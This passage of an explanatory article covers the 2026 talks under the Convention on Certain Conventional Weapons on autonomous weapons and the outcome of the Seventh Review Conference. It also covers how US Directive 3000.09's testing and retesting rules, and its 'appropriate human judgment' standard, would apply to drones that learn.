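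The number of states that want a treaty has grown. In September 2025, a group of 42 said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the Convention. Austria, one of the most active, complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, but still considered the result a solid basis for negotiation.

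The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, however many others support it. The consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, including those whose weapons a treaty would most affect, but it also lets those powers veto the clauses that would restrict them.

### Two more years

The parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

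Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise that leaves a treaty possible without committing states to one. The group of experts has two more years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb.

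Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Campaigners criticised the mandate as watered down.

If the experts settle only the legal form, a binding treaty could still contain a vague rule on learning. Agreeing that "mission parameters" include the software's criteria for recognising a target would restrict the learning drone more than changing "material" back to "significantly". The experts could also require states to compare each new version with the one that passed review, and to prevent changes to the recognition software during missions unless they could only make it more cautious.

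Until then, commanders still have to follow IHL. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons under Article 36, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the experts in March. Türkiye and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the United States conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

### What the US directive requires after learning

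US policy already contains a rule for weapons that learn. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing.

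If the way a system operates changes, for example through machine learning, the directive requires the department to test and evaluate it again. The new tests have to show that its safety features still work and that it still operates as intended.

The random-route drone could meet these requirements. Testers can fly it along many different routes, check that it always stays within the limits, and measure how often it mistakes a lorry for a radar. Their results still apply when the drone draws a new route, because the rule for drawing routes has not changed.

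Read strictly, the retesting rule would bar the learning drone from attacking with its revised software until someone had tested that software, which nobody can do during an hour's flight. The department could instead test how the drone learns by running it through thousands of simulated missions with different disguises and false signals. Such tests would be useful but would cover only the tricks the testers had thought of, and an enemy has good reason to look for others.

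The directive is also less strict about human involvement than about testing. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than human control. This could matter for commercial AI. Varella reports a clause, attributed to OpenAI's contract with the department, that bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If the policy requires only appropriate judgement, the clause may rule out less than it seems to. The department can also revise the directive, including the retesting rule, without the agreement of any other state.
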